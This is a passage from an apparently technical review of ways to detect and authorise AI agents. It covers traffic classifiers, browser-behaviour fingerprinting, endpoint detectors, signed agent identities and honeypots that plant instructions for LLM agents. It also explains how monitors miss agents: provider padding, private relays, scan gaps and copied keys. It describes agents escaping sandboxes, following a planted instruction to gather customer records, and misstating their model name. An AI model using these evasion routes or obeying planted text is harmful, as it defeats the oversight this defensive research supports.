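A company could set up such a test without much difficulty by recording a week of traffic from laptops with endpoint software, using the endpoint records to label each connection, and removing server names and addresses from the features. If a classifier can pick out the model calls with very few false alarms, it would probably also find some calls that go through a private relay. Because a relay may regroup the packets, the final test should include calls through a relay not used in training.

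The September benchmark provides some indirect evidence about models that run inside a company. Its traffic came from a server that the researchers ran themselves, much as an employee might run an unapproved one for colleagues. A sensor between the employee's server and the colleagues' laptops could record the same bursts. But the experiment didn't compare these bursts with traffic from databases, chat servers or other internal services. None of the user-side studies recorded a training job, so their scores don't apply to training.

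### Agents as visitors to a website

A website can collect much more information about a visitor than encrypted traffic reveals. Kang and colleagues tested their system, MARK, on the site with the button that appears only under the mouse pointer. They sent six agents to the site 30 times each: AutoGen, BrowserUse, Skyvern, and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. For comparison, they recruited 30 people and ran three traditional crawlers 30 times each. The classifier was a collection of 200 randomised decision trees, similar to a random forest.

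Kang and colleagues report an accuracy of 100% in their abstract. That figure depends on web-page scripts that record mouse movements, key presses and scrolling. The crawlers don't run scripts, so the result covers only people and the six agents. The table compares the kinds of features. Its last column gives averages without the crawlers, calculated from the paper's F1 scores for each class.

| Features | Where they are available | Average F1 with crawlers | Average F1 without crawlers |
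|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Website; roughly, from packet times, on the network | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| TLS and HTTP/2 settings | Website; only the TLS part on the network | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| HTTP headers | Website, after decryption | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | Only through scripts in the page | – | 1.00 |

The crawlers raise the averages because they are easy to recognise. They use older versions of HTTP and build their connections with different software from a browser's. An agent in a real browser is much harder to recognise. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connection settings and headers, and the classifier's F1 for Gemini was 0 with either kind of feature.

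Some of the other agents had obvious faults in their headers. A browser's headers indicate whether it is requesting a page, an image or something else. In 89% of its requests, BrowserUse sent combinations that no normal browser produces. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers indicated different browsers. A website can detect such faults immediately, but a developer can remove them in the next release.

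Early in a visit, the website has little data with which to identify the visitor. After three requests, the combined F1 was a little over 0.6, mostly thanks to TLS settings and headers. Request timing was nearly useless at that point, with an F1 of around 0.3, because three requests are too few to show an agent's pace. Mouse and keyboard features became more useful as the visit continued. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site could first serve a page without sensitive content, then decide what to serve next once it has identified the visitor.

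In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used much more data. They recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents, including ChatGPT's agent, Claude's browser extension, BrowserUse and Skyvern, on a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and took part in a forum. They also recorded 546 sessions from 56 students. All their features come from scripts in the page, not from network traffic.

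With properties of the browser and machine, such as screen size and fonts, boosted trees reached an average F1 of 0.82. With typing, scrolling and mouse features they reached 0.999. The differences were large:

- **Mouse.** The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while people moved the mouse continuously.
- **Typing.** ChatGPT's agent pasted its text. After releasing a key, BrowserUse waited about 5 milliseconds before it pressed the next one, and Skyvern about 10. People were far slower and less regular.
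- **Scrolling.** Skyvern and another agent, Manus, often jumped directly to the part of the page they needed. Claude and ChatGPT's agent moved down in steps, probably because they work from screenshots and have to look at each part in turn.

These features can help a website owner recognise an outside agent. They don't help a company's gateway, because the events happen inside the browser and the scripts belong to somebody else's site. A company could add such scripts to its own internal sites, for instance to find out whether an agent is filling in expense claims under an employee's name.

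### FP-Agent and Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls, which many websites use to block unwanted visitors. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from servers belonging to the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Comet, but those agents still finished their tasks.

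The comparison shows that a site can't rely on these free controls to keep out agents that use a browser. It doesn't compare the two detection methods fairly, because Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents on the same site. Cloudflare's controls are mainly for crawlers and have to work on millions of sites, where blocking real customers would be costly. A paid product might also have done better.

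Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the remaining one. With only typing, scrolling and mouse features, the F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser and machine properties raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those properties mostly reflected the computers on which the agents ran, and the test used the same computers as the training. An agent on a different laptop would have a different screen and fonts.

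### Shortcuts in the website tests

MARK's perfect score may depend partly on its test procedure. All visitors had to go through the same seven pages in a fixed order. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise, a button with a delayed response, in all 30 attempts. The features include which pages a visitor reached, so the classifier could use the missing page to separate these four from everyone else. A missing page would not distinguish them on a site where visitors choose which pages to open.

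To protect their privacy, the people in the experiment also used a laptop belonging to the researchers. A classifier that recognised this laptop's connection settings would therefore appear to recognise people. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify the machine, the F1 score for recognising people from TLS settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the overall average fell only slightly. The six agents also formed two groups according to the order in which they listed their encryption methods, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the processors of the machines running the agents. Moving an agent to another server could therefore put it in the other group.

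Perfect results on small samples are also less certain than they look. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 30 visits from an agent, the rule of thumb above gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, for its true error rate on that agent. Wang and colleagues' samples were much larger, but all the people in their study were students at one university.

More seriously, these detectors may recognise browser automation rather than AI. An agent's pointer jumps to a button because the software that controls the browser sends it there. Skyvern uses Playwright, a common tool of this kind, and Wang and colleagues trace Skyvern's sudden scrolling to Playwright's default behaviour. Web developers also use Playwright to test their sites with scripts that contain no AI. These scripts would probably make the pointer jump, paste text and scroll suddenly too. Neither experiment included such a script. MARK's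 crawlers were ordinary software, but they were easy to rule out because they don't operate a browser.

A ticket shop that wants to slow down all automated buyers doesn't need to know whether they use AI. A company that wants to know whether a model is making the decisions needs other evidence, such as how a visitor reacts to something unexpected. When a button moves, a fixed script fails or repeats itself, while an agent may look for the button elsewhere.

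### New versions of known agents

Agents change quickly, and the two website studies already report different behaviour for some of them. Wang and colleagues used a fixed version of Skyvern that types up to 20 characters with key presses and fills in the rest of a long text at once. In Kang and colleagues' recordings, Skyvern filled in forms without any key presses. Claude's browser extension normally filled in a whole field at once in Wang and colleagues' study, while Claude's interface for controlling a computer typed character by character in Kang and colleagues' study. A classifier trained on the typing behaviour in one study would have learned the wrong rule for the other.

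An agent's instructions can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude switched to key presses, but the others kept their usual method. During the same study, ChatGPT's agent began to report different browser properties, probably because OpenAI had changed the software. Neither team tested its classifier on later versions of the same agents, which would have shown how quickly the scores fall.

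### Six known agents and an unknown seventh

Most of the results so far come from *closed-set* tests, in which every example belongs to a class from the training data. A closed-set classifier gives the known classes confidence scores that add up to 100%. It therefore cannot label traffic from a new agent as unknown, and might instead assign 81% to Skyvern, 12% to AutoGen and 7% to the other known classes.

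If a site only needs to know whether a visitor is an agent, labelling a new agent "Skyvern" is good enough. Labelling that agent a person, or a harmless test script "Skyvern", is a more serious mistake. A perfect score on six known agents doesn't show how often the classifier would make either of these more serious mistakes, because the test included no new agents or test scripts.

*Open-set recognition* lets a classifier answer "none of these". The simplest method is to reject an example when no class receives a large enough share, such as 90%. This often fails, because a classifier can give one class a very high share even when the example is unlike anything in its training data. In Kang and colleagues' data, Skyvern and AutoGen filled in forms with almost no key presses. Trees trained on that data might give nearly all their votes to these two programs for any visitor who fills in a form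 with few key presses, including a person using a password manager.

Another method measures how far an example x is from the typical features of each known class k:

label(x) = the nearest class k, if d(x, k) ≤ r; otherwise "none of these"

Here d is a distance and r is a limit that someone has to choose. A small r makes the classifier reject known agents after every update, while a large r makes it accept unknown programs. A third option is to train on a broad "other" class of many different programs. This works well for unknown programs that resemble something in that class, so the choice of training programs matters a great deal.

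An open-set test has to include agents that weren't used to train the classifier or choose its limit. A researcher could leave out each agent in turn, as Zaro did with types of attack, and count how often the classifier gives the right answer for the omitted agent. Wang and colleagues state that their test was closed and that their classifier isn't designed to name unseen agents. They hope some differences between agents and people will carry over to new agents. This seems plausible for pointer jumps, at least until developers add artificial mouse movements.

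AgentPrint is the only one of these systems with an open-set result. The test also included 428 conversations with 166 GPTs outside the known set of 50, so the classifier first had to decide whether each conversation was with a known GPT. The average F1 fell only from 0.866 to 0.848.

That small drop is encouraging, but unknown GPTs made up only 5.5% of the conversations. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of the unknown conversations as known GPTs. In this dataset that would be 43 errors among more than 7,000 conversations, which would hardly affect the average. If the proportions were reversed, with 7,311 unknown conversations and 428 known ones, there would be 731 such errors, and most of the names the classifier gave would be wrong. A real network is closer to the reversed case, and most of its unknown traffic wouldn't come from a language model at all.

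The 166 GPTs also came from the same provider as the 50 known ones, and users reached them through the same website. The experiment therefore did not test recognition of an unfamiliar harness that calls an unfamiliar provider.

### Padding and batching by providers

Model providers have started to hide the traffic patterns that reveal an AI program, because the same patterns can reveal a patient's questions to a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network. This also makes it harder for a company to detect AI programs. *Padding* adds meaningless bytes so that packets have random or uniform sizes. With *batching*, the server collects several tokens and sends them together. The server can also insert dummy packets.

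McDonald and Bar Or tested all three countermeasures. Each made their classifiers less accurate, but none prevented classification completely. They also worked with providers on the first countermeasures, so traffic recorded before those changes may no longer represent current traffic. The Gemini and Nova models, which were the hardest to classify, may already have been sending larger batches.

Batching or padding replies would most affect a monitor that relies on the steady series of small packets. The small decision tree in the section on recorded traffic checks whether the median gap between packets is under 0.1 seconds and whether incoming packets average less than 600 bytes. If the provider sent a long reply in batches every half-second, the median gap would rise to about 0.5 seconds and the tree would label the flow "other". Padding every packet to 1,400 bytes would have the same result.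 A harness can also avoid the pattern without the provider's help by requesting the whole reply in one piece.

Other signs are harder to hide. An agent still uploads more with each call, waits while the model works, and pauses while its tools run. In the September benchmark, the researchers removed every feature based on packet sizes or amounts of data, and the forest still identified the type of task with a balanced accuracy of 54.0% or 58.7%, depending on how the team was organised, compared with 10% from guessing and 85–86% with all the features. A monitor that uses timing across whole episodes should therefore lose less accuracy to padding than one that examines single replies.

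A provider can suddenly start padding its traffic, and the detector may then miss agents with no visible sign of failure. A company can guard against this by running its own test agent every day and checking that the detector still recognises it.

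## Deciding whether an AI program is authorised

Even a classifier that recognised every AI program on a network would need internal records to determine which ones the company had approved. How much the traffic can help depends on whether the monitor uses only a program's behaviour or also the names of the program and the services it contacts.

### Agents and their behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis divide everything a detector can record about a program into behaviour and identity. Identity is anything that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package name, a server name or an address range reserved for one provider. Everything else is behaviour, including the processes a program starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Names of general-purpose components, such as the Windows command shell, count as behaviour because they don't identify a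 product.

Write β(p) for the behaviour of a program p and ι(p) for its identity. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins when

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

If programs a and b have the same behaviour β, a detector f that uses only behaviour gives the same output for both, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or raises a false alarm about b. Such pairs are easy to make. For example, suppose a script sends requests to a model over one long connection and passes commands to a shell. Changing the address so that the script contacts a package index instead turns it into an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour.

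This holds for any detector, including a neural network trained on millions of flows, but only if the twins are exact. Canale and Soulis note that it doesn't establish how many exact twins a real office has. A streamed reply from a model has a recognisable traffic pattern, and an agent often runs its next command just after a reply ends. Both count as behaviour, so a detector that used them might separate real agents from real automation. Canale and Soulis leave that test to future work.

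Deciding whether an agent is authorised is harder than telling apart two different agents that behave alike. An approved and an unapproved copy of the same agent can match in identity as well as behaviour, so the server name may not tell them apart either.

### Testing detectors on agents and twins

Canale and Soulis tested the argument on one Windows laptop with 12 small agents they wrote in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most of the agents sent a request to a real model service every five seconds and ran a harmless command in a shell each time. These requests used an invalid key so that the service would refuse them.

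Three more AI programs were not agents: a process that loaded software for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a script that called a model but had no tools. Nine other programs were harmless. Three of these ran the agents' exact scripts against the Python package index, the npm registry and a Microsoft web service. Five did ordinary development jobs such as `npm install`. The last ran git in a loop, with an environment variable set that programs normally use to find a model.

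The study compared four detectors. The first matched the names of known AI programs. The second, a behavioural rule, flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an open connection to port 443 and had started a shell. The third was a broader rule that flagged any program that did so. The fourth was Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector, which combines behaviour with identity. For example, it looks for a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a shell. The table gives the majority result of five runs.

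| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless programs flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other harmless program that both rules flagged was `npm install`. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Agent Detector found the three AI components as well.

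The twins differ from the agents only in the service they contact, so the experiment shows clearly that the two can be told apart by identity but not by simple behavioural rules. It is much weaker evidence of how well Agent Detector would work in a company. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis changed the detector after early runs, in which one version flagged the git loop and the next missed four of the agents, so those five programs are no longer independent tests. The final version detected two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with administrator rights, it missed one of these two every time.

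The model services rejected every request, so none of the agents received a streamed reply. The experiment therefore couldn't test the more detailed timing features that might distinguish a real agent from its twin.

### Names that expire and agents that pause

Agent Detector scanned each program within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest. It normally scans once an hour, so Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments to test how much the longer delay matters.

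Agent Detector can recognise a connection to a provider behind a shared content-delivery network only while Windows still has the provider's name in its cache of recent DNS lookups. In the first test, the researchers opened long-lived connections to four such providers and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. They did this three times. All 12 connections stayed open to the end, but the detector couldn't identify the provider for any of them after 295 seconds. It could identify three of the providers for two to five minutes. It could identify OpenAI for 55 seconds in the first run, 10 seconds in the second and not at all in the third. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection to such a provider open for hours.

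The second experiment used an agent that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector reported the agent in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of detecting it, the chance of missing it in all eight scans of a working day would be 0.62⁸, or about 2%. The connection alone was enough evidence because this agent used Anthropic's interface, which has its own address range. With a provider behind a shared network, the detector would also have needed to catch one of the agent's short-lived shells at the same moment, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. With a 10% chance per scan, the chance of missing the agent all day would be about 43%.

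Network monitoring can fill part of this gap. A company that logs lookups at its own DNS resolver can keep the names for as long as it likes, and a sensor at the gateway records connections continuously. Neither helps with an agent that uses an unlisted relay. Agent Detector missed such an agent in every run. The behavioural rules found it, but they would also have flagged its harmless counterpart.

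### What traffic reveals about an agent's task

Once a company knows that an approved agent is calling its usual provider, the server name gives no further information about what the agent is doing. Li and colleagues built the ANT dataset to find out how much the rest of the traffic reveals. It contains 3,114 episodes from Claude Code with three models, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model. All the traffic comes from agents, so researchers can't use the dataset to test how well a detector separates agents from other software.

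The agents worked on 20 tasks. Seventeen were ordinary work, such as fixing bugs, answering questions, checking scientific claims and operating web applications. The other three were misuse: writing code for known attack techniques, trying to break out of a restricted Python environment, and attacking a deliberately insecure web shop.

The researchers trained 13 published traffic classifiers to separate misuse from ordinary work, with the IP addresses hidden. The test set had 189 benign and 20 malicious episodes. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven found fewer than half of the malicious episodes. This table gives some of the results as counts, calculated from the published rates, and includes for comparison a detector that never raises an alarm.

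| Method | Accuracy | Malicious episodes found (of 20) | Benign episodes flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba (each) | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer (each) | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

AWF, a neural network first designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic, was exactly as accurate as the detector that does nothing. The most accurate method, Tik-Tok, made four mistakes in 209 episodes.

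YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer found nearly all the attacks on the web shop and none of the other misuse. An agent that attacks a website has to send it traffic, and scanning pages or trying one malicious input after another leaves a pattern in the flows. An agent that writes malicious code exchanges text with a model, edits files and runs tests, just as it does when it writes harmless code. The difference is in the text, which encryption hides. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts to get round a restriction, extra model calls and changes of strategy could still reveal such an agent. Four of the methods, including Tik-Tok, did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse, so the traffic from each kind must have differed in some way from that of ordinary work.

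This difference may not have been malice. Li and colleagues split the episodes at random within each task, so the malicious test episodes came from the same three tasks as the malicious training episodes. A classifier could score well by learning to recognise those tasks. A fairer test of misuse in general would leave one of the three out of training and test on it, as Zaro did with types of attack. The test set is also small, so Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 85% (17 out of 20) has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%.

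Malicious and unauthorised are also different labels. A security team may have permission to attack the company's own web shop with an agent, and that traffic would look much like a real attack. Conversely, an agent that summarises salary files without permission produces quite ordinary traffic.

Recognising the type of work may be more useful for authorisation. The same 13 methods sorted the test episodes into five scenarios: coding and data analysis, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and misuse. Accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727, compared with 0.344 for always guessing the most common scenario. Across all the methods, 35.1% of the scientific evidence episodes were labelled as general questions, plausibly because both consist mostly of searching, reading and writing an answer.

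Suppose a company has approved an agent only for general questions and treats any other label as a violation. The best method mislabels 27% of episodes overall. If the error rate for general questions is about the same, 100 legitimate episodes a day would produce about 27 false alarms. These labels are better used as context for alarms raised for other reasons.

Recognising single steps was harder still. Li and colleagues divided the episodes into segments, such as searching the web, installing a package or reading a file, and used a language model to help sort them into 47 groups. Eight classifiers labelled between 35.5% and 46.2% of the test segments correctly, mostly those of common types. The steps that would interest an investigator most, such as an attempt to use a stolen password, are among the rarer ones.

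When the researchers retrained eight classifiers on the model calls alone, accuracy on the five scenarios rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. It fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except the model calls. This supports the earlier suggestion to store packet timing mainly for connections to model services.

### An inventory of approved agents

Because traffic gives only hints about an agent's task, a company has to list what each agent may do. It makes sense for each entry to cover one combination of user, machine and agent. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's endpoint security product already counts local agents this way, but only for products on Microsoft's own list. An inventory of installed software also misses home-made agents.

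An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Coding agent, managed by the billing team |
| Users and machines | Twelve named developers, on company laptops |
| Purpose | Repair and test code in the billing repository |
| Model service | One provider, through the company's account |
| Internal servers | Code server, test server, package mirror |
| Outside sites | Public documentation, with downloads only |
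| Traffic | Up to 2.5 gigabytes per person per day |
| Review | Every three months, and after any change of harness |

The traffic limit should depend on the type of work. Coding and data-analysis episodes in ANT averaged 65 megabytes, so a developer who runs 20 of them a day would generate about 1.3 gigabytes, and a daily limit of 2.5 gigabytes would leave some room. Episodes on scientific evidence averaged 10 megabytes. A single limit for the whole company would be too strict for the coding agents or far too loose for the research assistants.

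A complete list of permitted servers is practical inside the company, where there are few of them and each has an owner. An agent that looks up documentation on the open web regularly visits new sites, so a complete list is impractical and a limit on uploads is probably more useful.

To build the initial inventory, Canale and Soulis recommend running a detector silently on a pilot group and using what it finds to complete the list of approved tools. The company still needs to decide on each program individually, because approving everything the detector finds would include any unapproved agents the pilot group was already using.

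The list also goes out of date. Canale and Soulis's catalogue once reported leftovers of a GitHub Copilot tool that was not on the laptop, because another Copilot product had started using the same settings folder. Changes in server names or address ranges can cause the same kind of mistake in network detection.

### A separate baseline for each agent

The inventory lists what an agent is allowed to do, and a baseline describes what it usually does. For example, an agent may be allowed to use the test server but have never sent it more than a few kilobytes. If it suddenly uploads a gigabyte, it breaks no rule in the inventory, but someone should still investigate the upload.

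Security practitioners give similar advice. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Paul Reid of the security company AttackIQ suggests first establishing what is normal for the agents on a network, including their tools and access to data. His colleague Jon Baker warns that an outside attacker working through an agent may not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He would look for access to unusual resources and actions that make no sense for the agent's role. This advice is based on experience and opinion, not measurement, but it fits the finding in the section on live traffic that anomaly detection works best where normal traffic varies little.

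A useful baseline for an agent would include the servers it contacts, the hours it runs, the number of model calls per episode, the size of its uploads and how often it contacts a new server. To build one, the monitor has to separate the agent's flows from the laptop's other traffic. It can match flows to endpoint records through the five-tuple, as Anderson and McGrew's system does, or the company can run the agent in a virtual machine with its own network address.

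Agents also start other programs, and the traffic of those programs belongs in the agent's baseline. Agent Detector follows the chain of processes upwards from an MCP server until it reaches a program that communicates with a model. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their experiment, and in an early run the detector attributed one of the test programs to that coding agent, which had started it.

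A baseline for one agent is built from less data than a baseline for an office, and an agent's work changes whenever its user starts a new project. A newly approved agent has no history, so it could start with the pilot group's pooled baseline and move to its own after a few weeks. Any misbehaviour in the data used to build a baseline will be treated as normal, so the check against the inventory has to run from the first day.

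### Signed identities

Names and addresses show which service a program contacts, but the program can misidentify itself. A browser or agent normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called the User-Agent, which anyone can copy. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six explicitly use a User-Agent like Chrome's, and 21 have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI.

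Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces the claim with a cryptographic signature. It works in three steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

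According to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a particular address signed the parts of the message that the signature covers. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. Meunier and Major leave authorisation out of the standard. If a coding agent signs one request for a page of documentation and another for a list of customers, both signatures are equally valid.

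A signature must also cover the name of the site, but it need not cover the page, the action or the content of the request. If it leaves these out, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. The recommended limit is 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the action, the full address and a digest of the content. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to a standards mailing list that he and a colleague were concerned the method might not be secure enough, and proposed tying each signature to its TLS connection.

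If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its web address, but websites may continue to accept signatures until their stored copies expire. Until then, the thief's requests are indistinguishable from the agent's. *AI Identity* (2026) notes more broadly that if someone copies an agent's key, its model and the software around it, cryptography cannot distinguish the copies. A signature also doesn't prove that a model is involved, because a scripted program can use an agent's identity too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

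Web Bot Auth is unfinished. The working group at the IETF, the body that sets most internet standards, approved its own first version on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). This draft may change, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Slides from an earlier IETF meeting list public implementations in five programming languages, and Cloudflare runs a programme that recognises signed agents. But ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Meunier and Major warn websites not to conclude anything from a missing signature, because most requests have none.

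The standard's signature travels inside the encrypted connection, so the website can check it, but a sensor at a company's gateway can't unless the gateway decrypts the traffic.

Signed identities may help more between a company's own servers, where the company can issue the keys and require every program to use them. According to *AI Identity*, standards groups mostly treat agents as workloads (programs that get their identity from the organisation running them) rather than as users. One method gives each workload a certificate to present when it opens a connection. Another, in a draft circulated by Sheffer (2026), signs each request, so the signature can still be checked even when a device between the two programs decrypts the traffic. This second method works only with HTTP, the protocol of the web.

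In all these methods, each agent needs its own key. If every agent in the billing team shares one key, a valid signature shows only that one of them sent the request.

### An approved agent contacts a database

Suppose the coding agent in the inventory entry has run on a developer's laptop for three months. One afternoon, a sensor on the internal network records 14 connections from the laptop to a database of customer accounts, and the database sends back 600 kilobytes. The company has issued the agent its own certificate, but the agent logs in to the database with the developer's account.

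| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records of the 14 connections | The laptop contacted the database, at these times and with this much data | Which program did it, and what the data were |
| Endpoint record of a Python process that the agent started | The connections came from the agent's process | Why the agent started it |
| Inventory entry without this database | The contact is outside the recorded permission | Whether the entry is out of date |
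| Baseline with no earlier contact | This is new for the agent | Whether it is wrong |
| Agent's certificate on the connections | The program that connected held the agent's key | Whether the request was part of the task, and whether someone had copied the key |
| Database log of the queries | Which records the agent requested | What the agent did with them |
| Agent's own log of the episode | Which instruction and which model reply came before the queries, if nobody has altered the log | Whether the person who gave the instruction was entitled to |

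The first five rows would be identical in at least three situations. The developer may have asked the agent to check a billing error against real accounts without anyone updating the inventory. The test the agent was repairing may have contained the address of the real database instead of that of the test copy. Or the agent may have read a bug report in which an outsider had planted an instruction to collect customer records. A better classifier for network traffic wouldn't help much, because every packet could be the same in all three situations.

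In IT Brew, Baker advises looking at what happened before and after the access. The agent's earlier log entries may contain the bug report with the planted instruction. The later flow records may contain a model call about 600 kilobytes larger than the previous one, which would suggest that the agent sent the customer records to the model provider. Sending them there could be a problem in all three situations, even the one in which the developer had a good reason.

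If the task was to repair a rounding error in an invoice, and the query log contains requests for the customers' names and addresses, the access was outside the task, whoever caused it. If the agent only listed the database's tables, the mistaken address is the more likely explanation. Someone who knows the task has to make this judgement, using both logs.

The case is hard partly because the agent used the developer's account. If the company gives the agent its own database account, with access only to the test copy, the real database will refuse the login and record the attempt under the agent's name. The company then doesn't have to infer from the traffic whether the agent had permission.

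## Using decoy servers to expose AI attackers

In the billing example, the agent's contact with the customer database was hard to judge because developers sometimes have a good reason to use it. A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a real machine but has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect.

In *SoK*, a review of research on decoys and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) trace the use of decoy servers to at least the 1980s. They note that attacks are hard to find in ordinary logs because harmless records vastly outnumber them. A decoy's log has few harmless records, so the analyst can skip most of that search. The analyst must still work out what kind of visitor made each contact, and Bridges and colleagues distinguish scripts, AI agents and people.

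A company can put decoys on its internal network as well as on the internet. If it places a fake customer database next to the billing team's test server, a single connection from the coding agent is enough to raise an alarm, even if the agent is too new to have a baseline. Someone still has to find out why the agent connected, as with the real customer database.

### Planted instructions and response times

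One of the first decoys for AI attackers went online in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, started with Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a Linux server with remote login over the SSH protocol. They planted instructions for language models in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. One instruction is to run `cat8193`, a command they made up. A visitor that obeys gets a second message, meant to make it disclose its original instructions.

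An ordinary attack script sends a fixed list of commands without interpreting the replies, so it never runs `cat8193`. Some of the tests also require a little general knowledge. In one, the visitor has to add the name of the first US president to the command. The *LLM Honeypot Explainer* from Palisade Research, where Reworr and Volkov work, gives the example "What sound do cats make?"

A curious person could pass these tests too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer.

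| Visitor | Obeys the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

Response time alone can't distinguish agents from scripts, because most of the automated attacks on the decoy also responded in under 1.7 seconds. A script's next command is already written, so the script can send it at once or after any delay its author chose. An agent has to send the decoy's output to a model and wait for the reply, which sets a minimum time for each decision. A response after a few milliseconds is therefore unlikely to come from a model, but a response after 1.5 seconds could come from an agent or a script. An agent can also write and run a script, and those commands will arrive at a script's speed.

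The 1.7-second limit also depends on how fast models responded in 2024. A model that reasons at length before it answers may take ten seconds or more, which would make it look like a person. One early visitor to the decoy obeyed the planted text but often waited over ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

The timing of requests across a whole session may be more useful than a single delay. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises one researcher's test of a decoy website, which received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address. The requests came in bursts with a "sawtooth" pattern, and the visitor changed tools and strategy partway through. An agent would probably behave this way if it ran a few commands, waited for its model and then ran a few more. But this was a single session,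 and nobody could confirm what sent the requests.

Reworr and Volkov's decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact with it and 8 potential AI agents in about three months. The latest count on the project's public page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, is from December 2025 and lists 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents, or about one potential agent per 1.2 million attempts. Three of the 14 also passed the timing test.

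Even 14 may overstate the number of separate attackers. The page traces the detections to seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses account for six of the detections. But the method counts only agents that obey planted text, and the count ends before the attacks of 2026. The count shows that a few such agents existed, but it is a poor estimate of how common they were.

### Services that require written input

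Newer agents often recognise planted instructions as a trick. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) compares such instructions with decoys that offer something the attacker wants but require certain information first. One of these decoys is an MCP server with passwords and keys for a group of electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to name the model it runs on and write several documents, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing any changes. Real companies often require such records, so the request looks normal.

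The documents help to identify the model because models differ in wording, organisation and choice of detail. Pasquini and colleagues count runs of two to five characters in an agent's texts and give more weight to the rarer ones. The average of these counts is the agent's fingerprint f. They then choose the model m with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

where T_m is the stored average for model m and μ is the average over all the stored examples. The cosine is close to 1 when two fingerprints differ from the average in the same way. To add a new model, the defender only needs to store a few examples of its writing.

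Agents often give a false model name even when they haven't been instructed to lie. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six older models before naming itself. The system therefore ignores a list of common false names and accepts the first plausible name that remains. If none remains, it identifies the model from its writing style.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 15 models, mostly in three harnesses, with seven kinds of attack task. The table shows how often the system identified the right model. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The login server asks only for a name, while a second decoy, the change desk, also asks for written plans.

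| Evidence | MCP server | Change desk | Login server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gives | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing style, for a task not used in training | 36% | 54% | – |
| Writing style, for a harness not used in training | 41% | 51% | – |
| Name and style together | 90–91% | 92% | – |

Most of the 90–92% accuracy therefore comes from agents that give their real names. Style adds only two to three percentage points, though using it is much more accurate than guessing.

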